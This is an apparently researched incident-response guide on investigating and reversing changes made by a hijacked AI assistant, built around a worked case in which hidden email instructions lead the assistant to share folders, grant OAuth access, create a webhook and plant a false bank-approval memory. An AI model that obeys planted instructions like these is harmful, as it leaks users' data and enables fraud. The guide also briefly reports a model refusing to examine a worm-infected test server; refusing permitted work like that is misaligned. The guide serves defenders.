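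Copilot's cloud agent also links to its session log in every commit message it writes, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). Anyone can type a similar line into a commit message, so investigators should open the link and check that the session contains the change.

Other assistants may keep their history with the vendor or on the user's computer. Investigators should export it before removing the product and ask the vendor to preserve its copy. The export may contain the attacker's hidden instructions, so investigators should quarantine it as they would a malicious email.

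In a transcript, tool calls are better evidence than the agent's replies. In Zenity Labs' coffee-invitation test, for example, Claude's reply gave no sign of the theft.

### Fix the compromise window

If the agent followed instructions in a hostile email, investigators check its activity from the time it read the email. If a malicious extension controlled the agent, they start from when the user installed the extension or received the update that made it malicious. After a breach at the integration vendor, they start from the earliest date the vendor gives for the break-in, which may be weeks before anyone noticed.

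Investigators usually have to start from the first thing that looked wrong. Microsoft suggests searching the audit log from immediately before the suspicious activity until the clean-up is finished, without filtering by type of activity at first. A search limited to file sharing, for example, would miss every other kind of change. The attacker may have acted before the first event anyone noticed, so it is safer to start the search several days earlier and move the start back again whenever an older suspicious event turns up.

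Nakash recommends writing down when someone first noticed the behaviour, which may be well before the response began, and the exact time of containment. Without the containment time, investigators can't tell whether a late log entry means the attacker still has access.

Carol's transcript shows that at 09:10 on 3 March she asked the assistant to summarize her mail. One message was a delivery notice with hidden instructions, which the assistant began to follow. Responders confirm the last cut-off on 12 March, so the window is nine days long.

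### List every service and every grant

Nakash suggests that investigators work outwards from the agent, checking its scopes, then the accounts it was connected to, then the data those accounts can reach, and finally what the agent did. The first three are mostly settings, so they are quick to collect, and they narrow the search of the logs.

Nakash treats the scopes as the fastest guide to the upper limit of the exposure, but the true limit can be higher. An assistant extension has no scopes to check, and an attacker with access to mail can get into other accounts, as happened at Composio. The list should therefore include every service the user had open in that browser and every service that sends codes or password resets to the mailbox.

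Microsoft's checklist for a compromised account includes the account's administrative roles and its multifactor authentication devices and methods, both of which are easy to miss. An attacker who has registered their own phone for multifactor authentication may be able to approve their own sign-ins. Microsoft also lists a changed telephone number in the company address book as a warning sign.

The same application may be connected to other people's accounts. In Google Workspace, investigators can filter the OAuth log by the application's ID to see which users authorised it during the period the log covers. They should also check the current list of connected applications, because older grants won't appear in the log. In an example from Nakash, a company has the same integration in 40 accounts, so securing one leaves the other 39 exposed.

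If a company runs its own agents on Google Cloud, investigators should also check there for unfamiliar agent instances, sessions, service accounts and agent identities. Google Cloud recommends these checks, though it describes its advice as informal.

### Search each service twice

The audit log can show who made a change and when, including changes that have since been undone. If an attacker shared a file with an outside account, copied it and removed the share an hour later, the file's current settings would look normal. Only the log would show that an outsider had access.

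But logs have gaps even before they expire. GitHub's audit log doesn't record who viewed a page or browsed a repository. Its workflow logs contain only what each step printed, so they don't show a command that sent a password elsewhere without printing anything. Slack's developer documentation says its log covers only some of the possible events. Google's login log records that a sign-in took place but not which system the person used, according to Google Cloud's *Audit logs for Google Workspace*.

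In the second search, investigators list the settings that exist now, covering the same mail rules, shares, webhooks, connected applications and saved instructions as the earlier checks. This finds changes that are no longer in the log or were never recorded there. But a setting may have no date or author. For instance, Gmail's list of filters doesn't show creation dates.

Investigators then compare the changes in the log with the list of current settings. A change that appears in both is the easiest to deal with. If a change appears only in the log, someone has already undone it, and investigators need to find out who did and what the attacker could have copied while it was in place. A setting that appears only in the current list may be older than the window, or the service may not have logged its creation.

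Investigators can sometimes date a change from its effects. Carol's mailbox has a filter that archives any message containing "security alert". One such message arrived on the afternoon of 3 March and is still in her inbox. The next arrived at 11:00 on 4 March and went to the archive, so someone must have created the filter between those two messages. Carol's assistant runs a scheduled mail summary at 08:00 each day, and the only run in that interval was on 4 March.

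### Was it the user, the agent or a thief?

Nakash points out that a user's own request, an instruction hidden in a document and a thief with a stolen token can all look like legitimate activity in a service's audit log. Investigators therefore often settle who was responsible late in the work. Combining the log with other evidence separates most cases:

| Who acted | Application in the log | Internet address | Agent's transcript |
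|---|---|---|---|
| The user | The browser or the user's usual app | The user's own | No matching action |
| Assistant extension | Same as for the user | The user's own | Matching action |
| Agent with an OAuth grant | The agent's own ID | The vendor's servers | Matching action |
| Thief with the agent's token | The agent's own ID | Usually unfamiliar | No matching action |
| Thief with the user's session cookie | A browser | Usually unfamiliar | No matching action |

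Investigators have the most trouble telling the user's actions from the assistant extension's, because the two share a session, a computer and an address. In *Workspace audit logs* (2026), Google announced that several of its logs, including those for Drive and Chat, would show the ID and type of the user's device. This helps rule out a thief on another computer, but it can't distinguish the user from an extension in the user's own browser.

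To find everything the agent changed, investigators need its transcript. If the transcript is missing, the timing of changes is the next best evidence. Five files shared within ten seconds suggest that software was acting, as does a change made while the user was on a plane. Neither proves that the agent was responsible, because people also share files in bulk and some other programs run on a timer.

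A matching action in the transcript shows that the agent made the change, but not why. To find out why, investigators have to read what came before it. If Carol asked for a mail summary and the assistant then opened a folder's sharing settings, the instruction probably came from something it read. A malicious extension can also type requests into the assistant, as LayerX's test extension did in the ClaudeBleed tests, and the transcript might then show those requests as the user's. The user should therefore check the requests as well as the actions.

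Some services now mark agents' actions in their logs. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, `actor_is_agent` is true for an agent's events, `agent_session_id` identifies the session, and `user` identifies the person who started it. Slack adds `acting_agent: Slackbot` when its built-in assistant acts for a user, and an example in Slack's *Audit Logs API methods & actions* also identifies the message that prompted the action. Google's *OAuth log events* describes two fields, "By an agent" and "User approved".

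A missing agent mark doesn't prove that a person acted. The marks that GitHub and Slack document are for their own assistants, Copilot and Slackbot, and Google's log can so far identify by name only agents from its Workspace Studio product. An outside extension that clicks buttons in the user's session will probably look like the user. Google's approval field is also limited, because it shows "True" if the user approved the action and is otherwise blank. Even an approval doesn't always prove that a person clicked, as the ClaudeBleed tests showed.

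When an agent has an OAuth grant, its actions are easier to tell apart from its user's because its requests carry an application ID. A thief who has stolen the agent's token uses the same ID, so investigators have to look for differences in behaviour, such as an unfamiliar IP address, a much larger volume of data or a type of request the agent had never made. The vendor can check whether its own servers sent a given request. This check can fail if the thief worked from inside the vendor's systems, as the Composio attacker could have done, because the requests would then come from the usual address.

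Investigators can reverse a plainly malicious change before they know whether the agent was hijacked or a thief used its token, but the answer affects where else they look. If the agent was hijacked, they need to check its memory and the text it read. If a thief used the token, they need to find out how it leaked and whether the vendor's other customers are affected.

### Search by application, token, address and time

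Once investigators have one entry that they know is malicious, they can use its identifiers to find others.

In Microsoft 365, each sign-in has a session ID, which passes to all the tokens that come from it, and each access token has its own identifier. Microsoft includes both in the logs of several services, though under different names:

| Log | Session | Single access token |
|---|---|---|
| Entra sign-in | Session ID | Unique Token Identifier |
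| Exchange Online | `SessionID` or `AADSessionId` | `UniqueTokenId` |
| SharePoint Online and Teams | `AADSessionId` | `UniqueTokenId` |
| Microsoft Graph activity | `SessionId` | `SignInActivityId` |

An investigator finds the suspicious sign-in in Entra, copies its session ID, exports the audit log for that user and period, and filters the export by that ID. The filtered log can show, for example, that one session read mail, downloaded files and posted in Teams. Filtering by token identifier narrows the results to requests made with one access token. Exchange omits these identifiers from some combined entries and from records generated by background processes, so searching by session alone can miss mailbox changes.

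An attacker who copies a user's refresh token or session cookie gets the same session ID as the user, so the ID alone doesn't prove who acted. A search by session ID can also miss later activity. In a case Microsoft describes, an attacker stole a user's credentials, started a new session and created applications to keep access and take data. If such an application later signs in with its own secret, its activity isn't part of the user's session, so investigators have to search for the application's ID separately.

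GitHub records a hash of the token used for each action. The hash is a fixed code calculated from the token that doesn't reveal it. GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise* explains how to calculate a leaked token's hash and search for it with `hashed_token`. Investigators who don't have the token can copy the hash from a suspicious log entry. The search finds only what GitHub logged, which leaves out API requests unless the enterprise arranged to stream them.

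In Google Workspace, the OAuth log includes the application's ID, the type of request, the address and the number of bytes in the response. The byte count gives a rough idea of how much data left the account. Only customers on certain editions, such as Enterprise Standard and Enterprise Plus, can see these requests. Others see when someone granted or revoked access. As with the Drive log, the search covers only the last seven days by default.

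Slack's *Using the Audit Logs API* shows that an entry for an application's action includes the application's name, ID and scopes. The API can't filter by application or IP address, so investigators need to export the entries and filter them afterwards. The log doesn't contain the text of messages. Useful events include `app_installed`, `app_scopes_expanded` and `file_public_link_created`. The `app_token_preserved` event records that Slack kept an application's token, usually after someone removed the application's owner or installer from the organisation, so responders who have just removed an employee's account should look for it.

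Investigators can use IP addresses to connect events across services, and can check the addresses against the lists that Vercel and Composio published. But a whole office or VPN may share one address, and an attacker can change theirs within minutes. A match is therefore a reason to look closer, but the lack of one does little to rule out an attacker.

Investigators also need to convert the times of all the entries to one time zone before comparing them. Google shows times in the time zone of the administrator's browser, while Slack's exported records count seconds from the start of 1970. If investigators miss an hour's difference, a change may seem to come before the email that caused it.

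### How well do AI agents investigate?

Security teams increasingly use AI agents for this work. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on ten cloud servers that the researchers had attacked over a network. For each server, the models received a copy of the disk, with alerts and scan results from a security product, and had to reconstruct the attack and write a clean-up plan. Only 30% to 40% of the attacker's actions could trigger alerts. The rest left no trace except changed files and settings, which the models had to find.

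Security experts divided the work into 280 checkpoints covering 52 abilities, such as finding a malicious scheduled task. A model could earn up to three points on a checkpoint for detection (finding the problem, giving enough evidence and identifying the cause) and up to two for planning (proposing the right fix and making it complete).

No model found and fixed everything on any server. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, earned 79.0% of the detection points and 65.7% of the planning points. Its scores cover nine servers, because it refused to work on the tenth, which contained a worm.

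The models were worse at detecting persistence mechanisms than more visible traces such as malicious files, processes and network addresses. On average they earned 58.8% of the detection points for persistence, compared with 75.4% for the more visible traces. A conventional scanner earned only 2.1% for persistence. Even the model with the best plans for removing persistence, Qwen3.7 Plus, earned only 49.4% of the points for removal. The plans often began with a correct step, such as deleting a malicious file, but left out others, such as replacing the leaked credentials.

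The three AI models that marked the reports were also among the models tested. Wang and colleagues averaged the judges' marks to limit any one judge's bias. Newer models, including Claude Opus 5, may do better. The test used disks, not the logs and settings of online services, so the percentages don't predict how well an agent would do on Carol's accounts.

The pattern is still a useful warning, because the models followed alerts well but rarely searched the whole server unprompted, and most changes in a hijacked account raise no alert. An investigator who uses an agent should give it a fixed list of places to check, and a person should compare its results with each service's settings pages. The agent should have read-only access and no way to send data out, because it will be reading text the attacker wrote.

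### Nine days and 14 changes

Carol's company has a Google Workspace edition that records individual API calls. Its Slack plan has no audit log, and its GitHub plan, Team, shows neither API activity nor Git events. The assistant's vendor keeps transcripts of Carol's chats but not of scheduled tasks. The two searches and a check of her mailbox find these changes:

| No. | When | Change | Evidence | Verdict |
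|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March, 09:11 | Outsider added as an editor of the supplier contracts folder | Transcript shows the assistant doing it after Carol asked for a mail summary | Malicious |
| 2 | 3 March, 09:13 | OAuth grant to an unknown application that can read and change mail | Same transcript; later requests come from a hosting company | Malicious |
| 3 | 3 or 4 March | Gmail filter that archives security alerts | Dated from the messages it moved; Carol didn't ask for it | Malicious |
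| 4 | 4 March, 14:20 | Budget shared with the company's accountant | Carol remembers it and emailed the accountant that day | Legitimate |
| 5 | 4 March, 22:47 | New Slack session opened with an emailed code | Code is in the trash; the unknown application read mail in the same minute | Malicious |
| 6 | 5 March, 10:05 | Calendar shared with a new colleague | The colleague confirms it | Legitimate |
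| 7 | 5 March | Meeting-notes application added to Slack | Under Carol's name; she may have clicked on it | Uncertain |
| 8 | 6 March, 11:30 | Deploy key added to a GitHub repository | A developer had asked Carol for it | Legitimate |
| 9 | 6 March, 08:02 | GitHub webhook to an unknown address | Created during the scheduled summary; nobody recognises the address | Malicious |
| 10 | 7 March, 19:30 | OAuth grant to Zapier, covering Drive | Carol's home address, on a Saturday; she used Zapier years ago | Uncertain |
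| 11 | 9 March, 09:30 | Gmail filter that labels newsletters | Transcript shows Carol's request | Legitimate |
| 12 | 9 March, 15:45 | Price list opened to anyone with the link, then closed 45 minutes later | Carol's own computer; no matching action in a transcript | Uncertain |
| 13 | 10 March, 08:03 | Note in the assistant's memory that a supplier's new bank account is approved | Saved during the scheduled summary; the supplier has not changed banks | Malicious |
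| 14 | 11 March, 16:10 | Scheduled summary moved to 07:30 | Transcript shows Carol's request | Legitimate |

Of the 14 changes, six are malicious, five are legitimate and three are uncertain. Investigators found eight in the logs and five only in lists of current settings: the two filters, the Slack application, the memory note and the new time for the summary. They found the Slack session by searching the mailbox for sign-in codes. They would have missed the price list if they had checked only current settings, because the link was already closed.

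Investigators identified several legitimate entries from Carol's memory, but looked for a second piece of evidence where they could. People forget what they clicked a week ago, and someone worried about blame may claim a change that wasn't theirs. An email to the accountant on the same day, for example, is better evidence than someone's uncertain memory of making the change.

The three uncertain changes need different evidence. On an Enterprise plan, Slack's log would probably show the session and IP address used to add the new application. For the Zapier grant, Carol can sign in to her old Zapier account and check for an automation that uses Drive. If there isn't one, the grant may be connected to someone else's account. A colleague may remember asking for the price list. If nobody does, the investigators can't tell whether Carol or the assistant shared it, and they should record it as a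 possible leak because Google's log doesn't identify anonymous readers.

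## In what order should access be cut and the changes reversed?

Responders should generally cut off the attacker before undoing their changes, because an attacker who still has access can make the same changes again. Carol's company could remove the outsider from the supplier contracts folder in seconds, but a hijacked assistant could add them back just as fast. Cutting off an attacker usually takes several actions, since each one leaves some kind of access open.

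### What survives each action

In this table, "changed settings" means the mailbox rules, shares, webhooks and automations that the attacker added.

| Action | What it ends | What can survive it |
|---|---|---|
| Uninstall the agent or extension | Its activity on that computer | Sessions, tokens, all changed settings, and any memory the vendor stores |
| Sign out | The session on that device, or every session if the user chooses that option | OAuth tokens and all changed settings |
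| Change the password | Sign-ins with the old password, and some tokens | Many OAuth tokens, app passwords in Microsoft 365, and all changed settings |
| Revoke sessions | Browser sessions and, at Microsoft, the user's refresh tokens | Access tokens that haven't expired, sessions that other apps manage themselves, and all changed settings |
| Delete the connection at the vendor | The vendor's own use of the account | The token, including a thief's copy, and all changed settings |
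| Revoke the grant at the provider | That application's tokens for that user | Browser sessions, other applications' grants, and all changed settings |
| Disable the account | The user's sign-ins | Bots, application secrets, deploy keys, tokens at some providers, and changed settings, some of which only pause until someone re-enables the account |

None of these actions reverses changes to settings, so responders have to do that separately. They also have to replace any passwords and keys for other systems that the attacker found in the account.

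Revoking sessions does not always end access immediately, because access tokens already issued can keep working. In Microsoft 365 they last an hour by default, according to CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025). Microsoft also notes that an app may keep its own session cookie, which works until the app ends the session. An employee who opened an expenses tool through the company login could still be signed in there after an administrator revoked all their sessions in Entra.

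### Seven steps

1. Save the evidence that the later steps would destroy.
2. Stop the agent and disable the account.
3. Revoke sessions, tokens and grants at each provider.
4. Record the changed settings, then remove them.
5. Replace every secret the attacker could have read.
6. Clean the agent's memory, instructions and scheduled tasks.
7. Reconnect services one at a time, with narrower scopes.

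Responders should save evidence before cutting access only if they can do it quickly. The security company Reco, which published Nakash's runbook, fits this into the first 15 minutes. Responders export the agent's scopes, connected accounts and recent activity, take screenshots, and check whether the agent is currently sharing files with outsiders. They then revoke its access and record the exact time. If data is leaving, they should skip the remaining exports and cut access immediately. Most of the providers' logs will still be there an hour later, but the list of scopes may disappear when the grant is revoked.

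For the second step, Microsoft strongly recommends disabling the account until the investigation is complete, and treats a password reset as the next best option. If the account is disabled, nobody has to send the user a new password while the mailbox may still be exposed. In the Entra admin center, an administrator opens the user's properties, clears "Account enabled", saves, and then chooses "Revoke sessions" on the user's overview page (Microsoft, 2026). Administrators can use PowerShell to do the same for many users or to disable a user's registered devices.

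An administrator may lack the rights to disable a compromised account. According to Microsoft, the User Administrator role can disable ordinary accounts, but disabling another administrator's account requires the Privileged Authentication Administrator role.

Disabling the user may not stop an agent that has its own identity in Entra. Datadog Security Labs explains how to disable and then delete such an identity, or the "blueprint" from which an organisation creates agent identities. If the blueprint is compromised, disabling one agent is probably not enough. AdminDroid, which makes reporting tools for Microsoft 365, describes a page in Entra where administrators can mark an agent as compromised and end its sessions.

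Responders can start the fourth step before the last access token expires, but they need to repeat it afterwards. For example, if they revoke a refresh token at 12:00 and delete a malicious share at 12:10, but an access token remains valid until 12:50, the attacker could recreate the share at 12:30. Checking again after 12:50 would find the new share, and the attacker would have no token left to create another.

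In the fourth step, it makes sense to start with anything that sends data out, such as forwarding rules and webhooks, and leave filters that only hide mail until later. Responders should disable each item before deleting it, where the service allows that.

Guides differ on which secrets to replace in the fifth step. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) from OWASP, a software security non-profit, advises rotating the keys, tokens and secrets "used during the exposure window". This is too narrow for a hijacked mail assistant, because an attacker can also copy a cloud key that someone emailed three years ago and nobody has used since. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises rotating any keys the integration could have accessed, including the one in the old email. According to the trade publication TechInformed, Microsoft's 2026 playbook for AI incidents also calls for action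 on exposed credentials when there is no sign that anyone has used them.

The sixth step follows the fourth and fifth because a cleaned agent may read the same mailbox and files again, and responders should have quarantined the hostile text before it does.

Before re-enabling the account, responders should remove any second-factor devices the attacker registered, then reset the password. Microsoft recommends resetting it twice if the account is copied from a company's own Active Directory server, to reduce the risk that an attacker signs in with a stored form of the old password. If the attacker sent spam from the mailbox, Microsoft may have blocked it from sending mail, and an administrator has to lift that block separately.

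The last step, reconnecting the agent, is a chance to reduce what it can reach, but a user who doesn't review the permissions may accept the same broad ones as before. The mail assistant that drafts replies needs `gmail.modify`, so if its earlier grant included `gmail.settings.basic`, the user should refuse that scope or ask the vendor why the assistant needs it.

### What goes wrong when steps change places

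The most harmful mistake is probably emailing a new password to a mailbox that still forwards its mail to the attacker. Unless a second factor stops them, the attacker can sign in before the user has read the message. Microsoft warns against emailing the new password for this reason. Responders should give it to the user by phone or in person, and wait until the forwarding has stopped before requesting reset links from other services.

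Replacing secrets too early can also expose the new ones to the attacker. If an attacker has planted a workflow in a GitHub repository and a developer stores a new cloud key there, the attacker may get the key the next time the workflow runs. The same could happen to a new password in a document that an outsider can still open. But some secrets, such as the password to a live customer database, need replacing before the investigation is finished, because leaving the database exposed for several days is worse than changing the password twice. If the attacker might have seen the new password, responders should replace it again after the clean-up.

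Deleting the connection at the vendor before revoking its token can make the token harder to revoke, because the vendor may need the connection's details to ask the provider to do it. Without them, the user may have to find the grant at the provider and revoke it there. Deleting first can also erase the record of what the connection could reach.

If a company runs its own sign-in server with Microsoft's AD FS software, CISA says responders should always revoke refresh tokens after issuing new AD FS certificates. This is likely because the server uses a certificate to prove that each sign-in is valid, so if responders revoked the tokens first, an attacker with a copy of the old certificate could sign in again and get new ones.

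Deleting an account or identity too early can destroy evidence or break things that depend on it. Google Cloud recommends disabling a suspect service account first and deleting it only when responders are confident it is safe to do so. To help them decide, Google's Activity Analyzer shows when a service account or key last called a Google service.

### Cut access at once, or watch first?

Some responders prefer to watch an attacker before acting. If responders close only the way in they know about, the attacker may notice and switch to one they haven't found, or start deleting evidence. Google Cloud's informal advice for threats to AI systems is to investigate and assess before acting, partly because its recommended steps could disrupt operations. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, calls for forensic copies before containment.

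The case for cutting access quickly is stronger when the attacker works through connected services, because the attack can be over in hours. After its breach, Composio asked customers to check their GitHub activity from a period of eight hours and ten minutes. If a team had watched for a day before cutting access, the attack could have finished first. In Zenity's test, running the code once shared every file in a Drive.

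Watching the attacker also adds less information here than on a hacked computer. Switching off an infected machine destroys whatever was only in its memory, but connected services keep their logs and lists of settings on the provider's servers, where investigators can still read them after the attacker has gone. Watching reveals only what the attacker uses during that time. A stolen refresh token held in reserve would produce no activity, but a list of grants would still show the application it belongs to.

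Most guidance favours speed. Microsoft says to block access as soon as possible, and OWASP's example target for a critical incident is containment within 15 minutes. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises stopping ongoing harm first and keeping containment reversible. Disabling an account or deactivating a webhook stops the harm and can be undone if the alarm was false.

The main danger in acting fast is cutting access piecemeal. Responders should spend a few minutes listing the sessions, grants and agents they already know about, then cut them all at nearly the same time. They should also discuss the plan somewhere the attacker can't read. OWASP suggests a second channel outside the organisation's systems, such as Signal, which matters if the attacker might have a session in the company's Slack.

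When responders don't yet know where the attacker's changes are, Matsuoka recommends starting by revoking the agent's credentials, blocking its outgoing network traffic, turning off automatic forwarding and synchronisation, and making shared storage read-only. These measures work even if nobody has found the hostile instruction, and they leave most of the evidence in place. If a company still has a good reason to watch, such as a request from the police, it should first make sure the agent can't send or change anything.

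### Full revocation and the outage it causes

Revoking access broadly can disrupt customers, as Composio's mass deletion of keys did when it stopped their programs. OWASP says containment should be "immediate and proportionate to business impact", and recommends checking what depends on a model before taking it offline. AWS (2026) suggests deciding what an organisation can isolate without breaking production, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be.

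When people use an agent directly, revoking all its tokens usually causes only a small outage. If 40 employees have connected the same compromised assistant and each needs ten minutes to reconnect it, full revocation takes under seven hours of staff time. Revoking all 40 is better than checking each account to decide which can keep their tokens, because checking would probably take longer and one mistake would leave the attacker with access.

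The choice is harder when a program that can't stop, such as one that processes orders, uses the same credential. Responders can create a new credential, switch the program to it, and then revoke the old one. The thief keeps access during the switch, but the company may be able to limit how the old credential can be used. Composio restricted existing keys to the internet addresses that each customer had used in the two weeks before the incident. This blocked some customers with valid keys, typically because they used a VPN or their address had changed. An address limit doesn't stop a thief who works from inside the vendor's own systems.

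Composio's response also shows the problem with revoking in stages. It first contacted a small group of affected users on 21 May, warned on 23 May that its own API keys might have leaked, and later that day recommended that all customers ask their users to revoke their connected accounts. Some customers received a precautionary notice after an earlier all-clear. Composio was still learning what the attacker had reached, so its early advice wasn't necessarily careless. But if a vendor can't yet tell which tokens are safe, its customers are better off revoking them all at once than waiting for each update.

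### What the official and industry guides leave out

No guide described here covers the whole sequence:

| Guidance | Main steps | What those steps leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, for a compromised mailbox | Disable the account; revoke sessions; check second-factor devices, approved applications, administrative roles and mail forwarding | File shares, webhooks and automations |
| Google Cloud, for AI systems | Delete the agent's running instance; disable service accounts and their keys; revoke roles | Gmail filters and forwarding; Drive shares |
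| OWASP | Isolate the model; rotate secrets; check or replace the model and its data | Mailbox rules, file shares and webhooks |
| CoSAI | Copy evidence; disable the agent's tools; reset its memory; rotate keys; restore service in phases | Mailbox rules, file shares, webhooks and OAuth grants |

The guides for AI incidents are mostly about repairing the AI system. OWASP's steps include retraining models, verifying model files and removing poisoned training data. These steps matter to a company that builds its own model, but Carol's company can't retrain its vendor's model and doesn't need to. The Microsoft mailbox guide is closer to what it needs, although Microsoft wrote it for stolen accounts in general, not for agents.

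Some of these gaps are deliberate. CoSAI limits its framework to problems specific to AI and refers readers to existing guidance, including NIST's, for the rest. But NIST left detailed procedures out of its current edition, so a responder who follows that reference won't find instructions for removing a Drive share.

Other documents fill part of the gap. Microsoft's separate playbook for compromised applications covers disabling the application and recovering afterwards. Microsoft's AI playbook, as TechInformed describes it, includes searches for active agents, agents with external tools, and agents that anyone can use without signing in. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre tells responders to find out whether data left through emails, webhooks or uploads, and whether anyone enabled a plugin or broadened permissions. A small organisation could reasonably start with that short list, then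 use the providers' own pages for each kind of change.

### Checking that the reversal worked

An empty settings page is encouraging, but it is better to test whether the access still works. Besides trying a revoked token, responders can run a simple test for each kind of change:

- **Mailbox rule:** Send a message from an outside account that contains the rule's keyword. It should reach the inbox, and the message trace should show no copy going elsewhere.
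- **Shared link:** Open the old link in a private browser window. The service should refuse.
- **Webhook:** Trigger the event, for example by opening a test issue in the repository. No new delivery should appear in the service's records.
- **Agent:** Give the cleaned agent a harmless copy of the hostile message in a test account with no real data. It should ignore the instructions.

The agent test is the weakest of the four, because a planted memory may not affect the task in the test. CoSAI recommends trying to reproduce the attack before returning a system to service, and Matsuoka recommends tests with decoys, such as a fake password file that no real task would need. If the agent opens the decoy, responders know that something is wrong before the agent has access to anything valuable.

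Responders should list the settings again after a day or two and after about a week, and compare each list with the one they saved after the clean-up. Anything that has come back may be the attacker's, or it may have a harmless explanation. During Composio's investigation, customers saw a key named "composio-service-key" appear repeatedly. Composio said this was a known bug and the key was safe to delete, but a customer who didn't know that would have been right to investigate.

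Alerts on the attacker's old identifiers are also useful, including the revoked application's ID, the token's hash, the forwarding address, and the internet addresses in the logs. An attempt to use a revoked token means someone still has a copy, and the log may show their current internet address. If a vendor was the source of the breach, OWASP recommends asking the vendor for a written statement of what it fixed and what risk remains. The customer should still run its own tests, because the vendor can't see rules or shares in the customer's accounts.

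### Carol's accounts, in order

On the morning of 12 March, Carol's company spends the first 15 minutes collecting evidence. An administrator exports the Google logs, copies the assistant's transcript and takes screenshots of the contracts folder's sharing list. The team then works through the changes, using the numbers from its inventory. It discusses the work by phone because the attacker may still be reading Carol's Slack messages.

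| Time | Action | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 10:20 | Switch off the assistant extension, pause its scheduled summary and suspend Carol's Google account | |
| 10:25 | Block the unknown mail application for the whole company | 2 |
| 10:30 | Remove the outsider from the contracts folder | 1 |
| 10:40 | Sign Carol out of all other Slack sessions | 5 |
| 11:15 | Deactivate the GitHub webhook, save its deliveries, then delete it | 9 |
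| 11:40 | Remove the meeting-notes application from Slack | 7 |
| 12:00 | List all grants and shares again | |
| 13:30 | Re-enable the Google account and give Carol a new password in person | |
| 13:40 | Delete the filter that archives security alerts, and revoke the Zapier grant | 3, 10 |
| 15:00 | Delete the assistant's memory | 13 |

The team ends the attacker's Slack session only after closing the mailbox, because the attacker opened the session with an emailed code and could otherwise request another. The team removes the filter later still, because Carol has to be signed in to delete it, and it hides mail without sending any out. The team also leaves the Zapier grant until the afternoon. A colleague uses Zapier for invoices, so blocking it for everyone would interrupt his work, and Google's log shows that Carol's grant has never been used to make a request to Drive.

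The saved webhook deliveries include a GitHub issue in which a developer had pasted the password for a test server. The team replaces that password and two others it finds in Carol's mail. It also lists every service that sends sign-in codes or password resets to her address, ends her open sessions in each, and checks any sign-in records.

The Drive log shows that the outsider opened nine files and edited one, a supplier's contract, replacing the bank details with those of the account that the assistant's memory listed as approved. Someone restores the earlier version of the contract, and the finance manager calls the supplier on the number in the signed paper copy. She holds the payment due on 16 March until she has confirmed the original account. Deleting only the memory note would have left the false details in the contract, where a person could have copied them.

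Carol's assistant had only 11 saved preferences, so she deletes them all and retypes the four she misses. The team moves the fake delivery notice out of the mailbox and into storage that no agent can read. Carol then reinstalls the extension with approval prompts on and access only to her mail and calendar sites. Browser access has no scopes to trim, so the list of permitted sites limits what the extension can reach. The scheduled summary stays off for now.

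The three uncertain changes have different outcomes. On 13 March a designer asks what happened to the meeting-notes application, which Carol had added at the designer's request. An administrator reinstalls it in a few minutes, so removing it on suspicion did little harm. Carol finds no automation in her old Zapier account and can't explain the grant, but nobody had used the grant and it has been removed. No one remembers sharing the price list with anyone who has the link. There is nothing left to reverse, so the team records a possible leak and tells the sales manager that competitors may have seen the prices.

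A test message containing "security alert" arrives in Carol's inbox and stays there. Lists of settings taken on 14 and 19 March match the one the team saved after the clean-up, apart from the reinstalled Slack application. The clearest sign that the share is closed is that the attacker requests access to the contracts folder from the outsider's address on the evening of 13 March. Google emails the request to Carol, and she declines it.

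## What can be set up beforehand to make such an incident shorter?

Several measures would have shortened Carol's nine-day compromise window. Some stop an attacker from leaving a particular kind of change behind, and others help someone notice the change sooner.

### Block forwarding to outside addresses

Blocking automatic external forwarding stops mailbox rules from sending mail out of the organization after a password reset. Microsoft 365 does this by default. According to Microsoft, the setting "Automatic - System-controlled" once allowed external forwarding and now means "Off". Mail that a rule tries to forward outside bounces. The rule stays in the mailbox, which Push Security considers an advantage because it still shows that someone got into the account.

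Gmail, by contrast, allows automatic forwarding unless an administrator turns it off or limits it to the organisation's own addresses, according to Google's *Let users automatically forward their own Gmail emails*. Google's *Disable automatic forwarding* says that turning it off also stops existing filters from forwarding. The change can take 24 hours to reach every account, so administrators should make it before an incident.

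Microsoft's block doesn't cover forwarding between colleagues, so an attacker who controls a second mailbox in the company can still collect mail there. It also doesn't stop rules that hide mail, such as the filter Carol's attacker created to archive security alerts.

### Require an administrator to approve new grants

This prevents an attacker, or a hijacked agent, from connecting a new application to an employee's account. It would probably have prevented two of the six malicious changes in Carol's case: the grant to the unknown mail application and the Slack session that the attacker opened with a code read through that application.

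By default, Google lets users connect any third-party application. Administrators can mark a service such as Gmail or Drive as "Restricted", so that only applications they have approved can use it. Google then revokes the tokens of unapproved applications that are already connected. If Vercel had done this before the Context.ai breach, Google would probably have revoked the forgotten grant. Administrators should first download the list of connected applications, or they may cut off tools that people need.

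Microsoft's default app consent policy began requiring approval for four file and site permissions in August 2025, and for 20 more covering mail, calendars, chats and meetings that autumn, according to Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy now blocks 20 additional permissions*. Organisations with their own consent policy don't get these changes. Existing grants remain, as Microsoft notes, so administrators have to review them separately.

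Microsoft's published list doesn't include `Mail.Send`, so an employee could still approve an application that sends mail in their name. Six mail programs, including Apple Mail and Thunderbird, are exempt from some of the mail restrictions. CISA's baseline is stricter and lets only administrators approve third-party applications, according to Maester's *Default Authorization Settings*.

The usual objection to approval queues is that they push staff towards unapproved tools. This is a serious problem for AI agents, because an employee who can't get a grant approved can install an assistant extension, which doesn't need a grant. The company would then have an agent with broader access and a poorer record of what it did. None of the guidance cited here measures how often this happens.

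Google gives users a button to request an application, which puts it in a queue for an administrator to review. In an announcement that Devicebase reposted, Google says this makes it less likely that users are completely blocked. The button helps only if an administrator responds promptly. Companies can shorten the queue by approving a few popular assistants in advance and letting users accept low-risk scopes themselves. They should also control which browser extensions people can install.

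### Narrow the scopes

An agent that can only read can't create mail filters, share files or add webhooks. In Google Workspace, administrators can limit an application to read-only access by choosing which scopes it may request.

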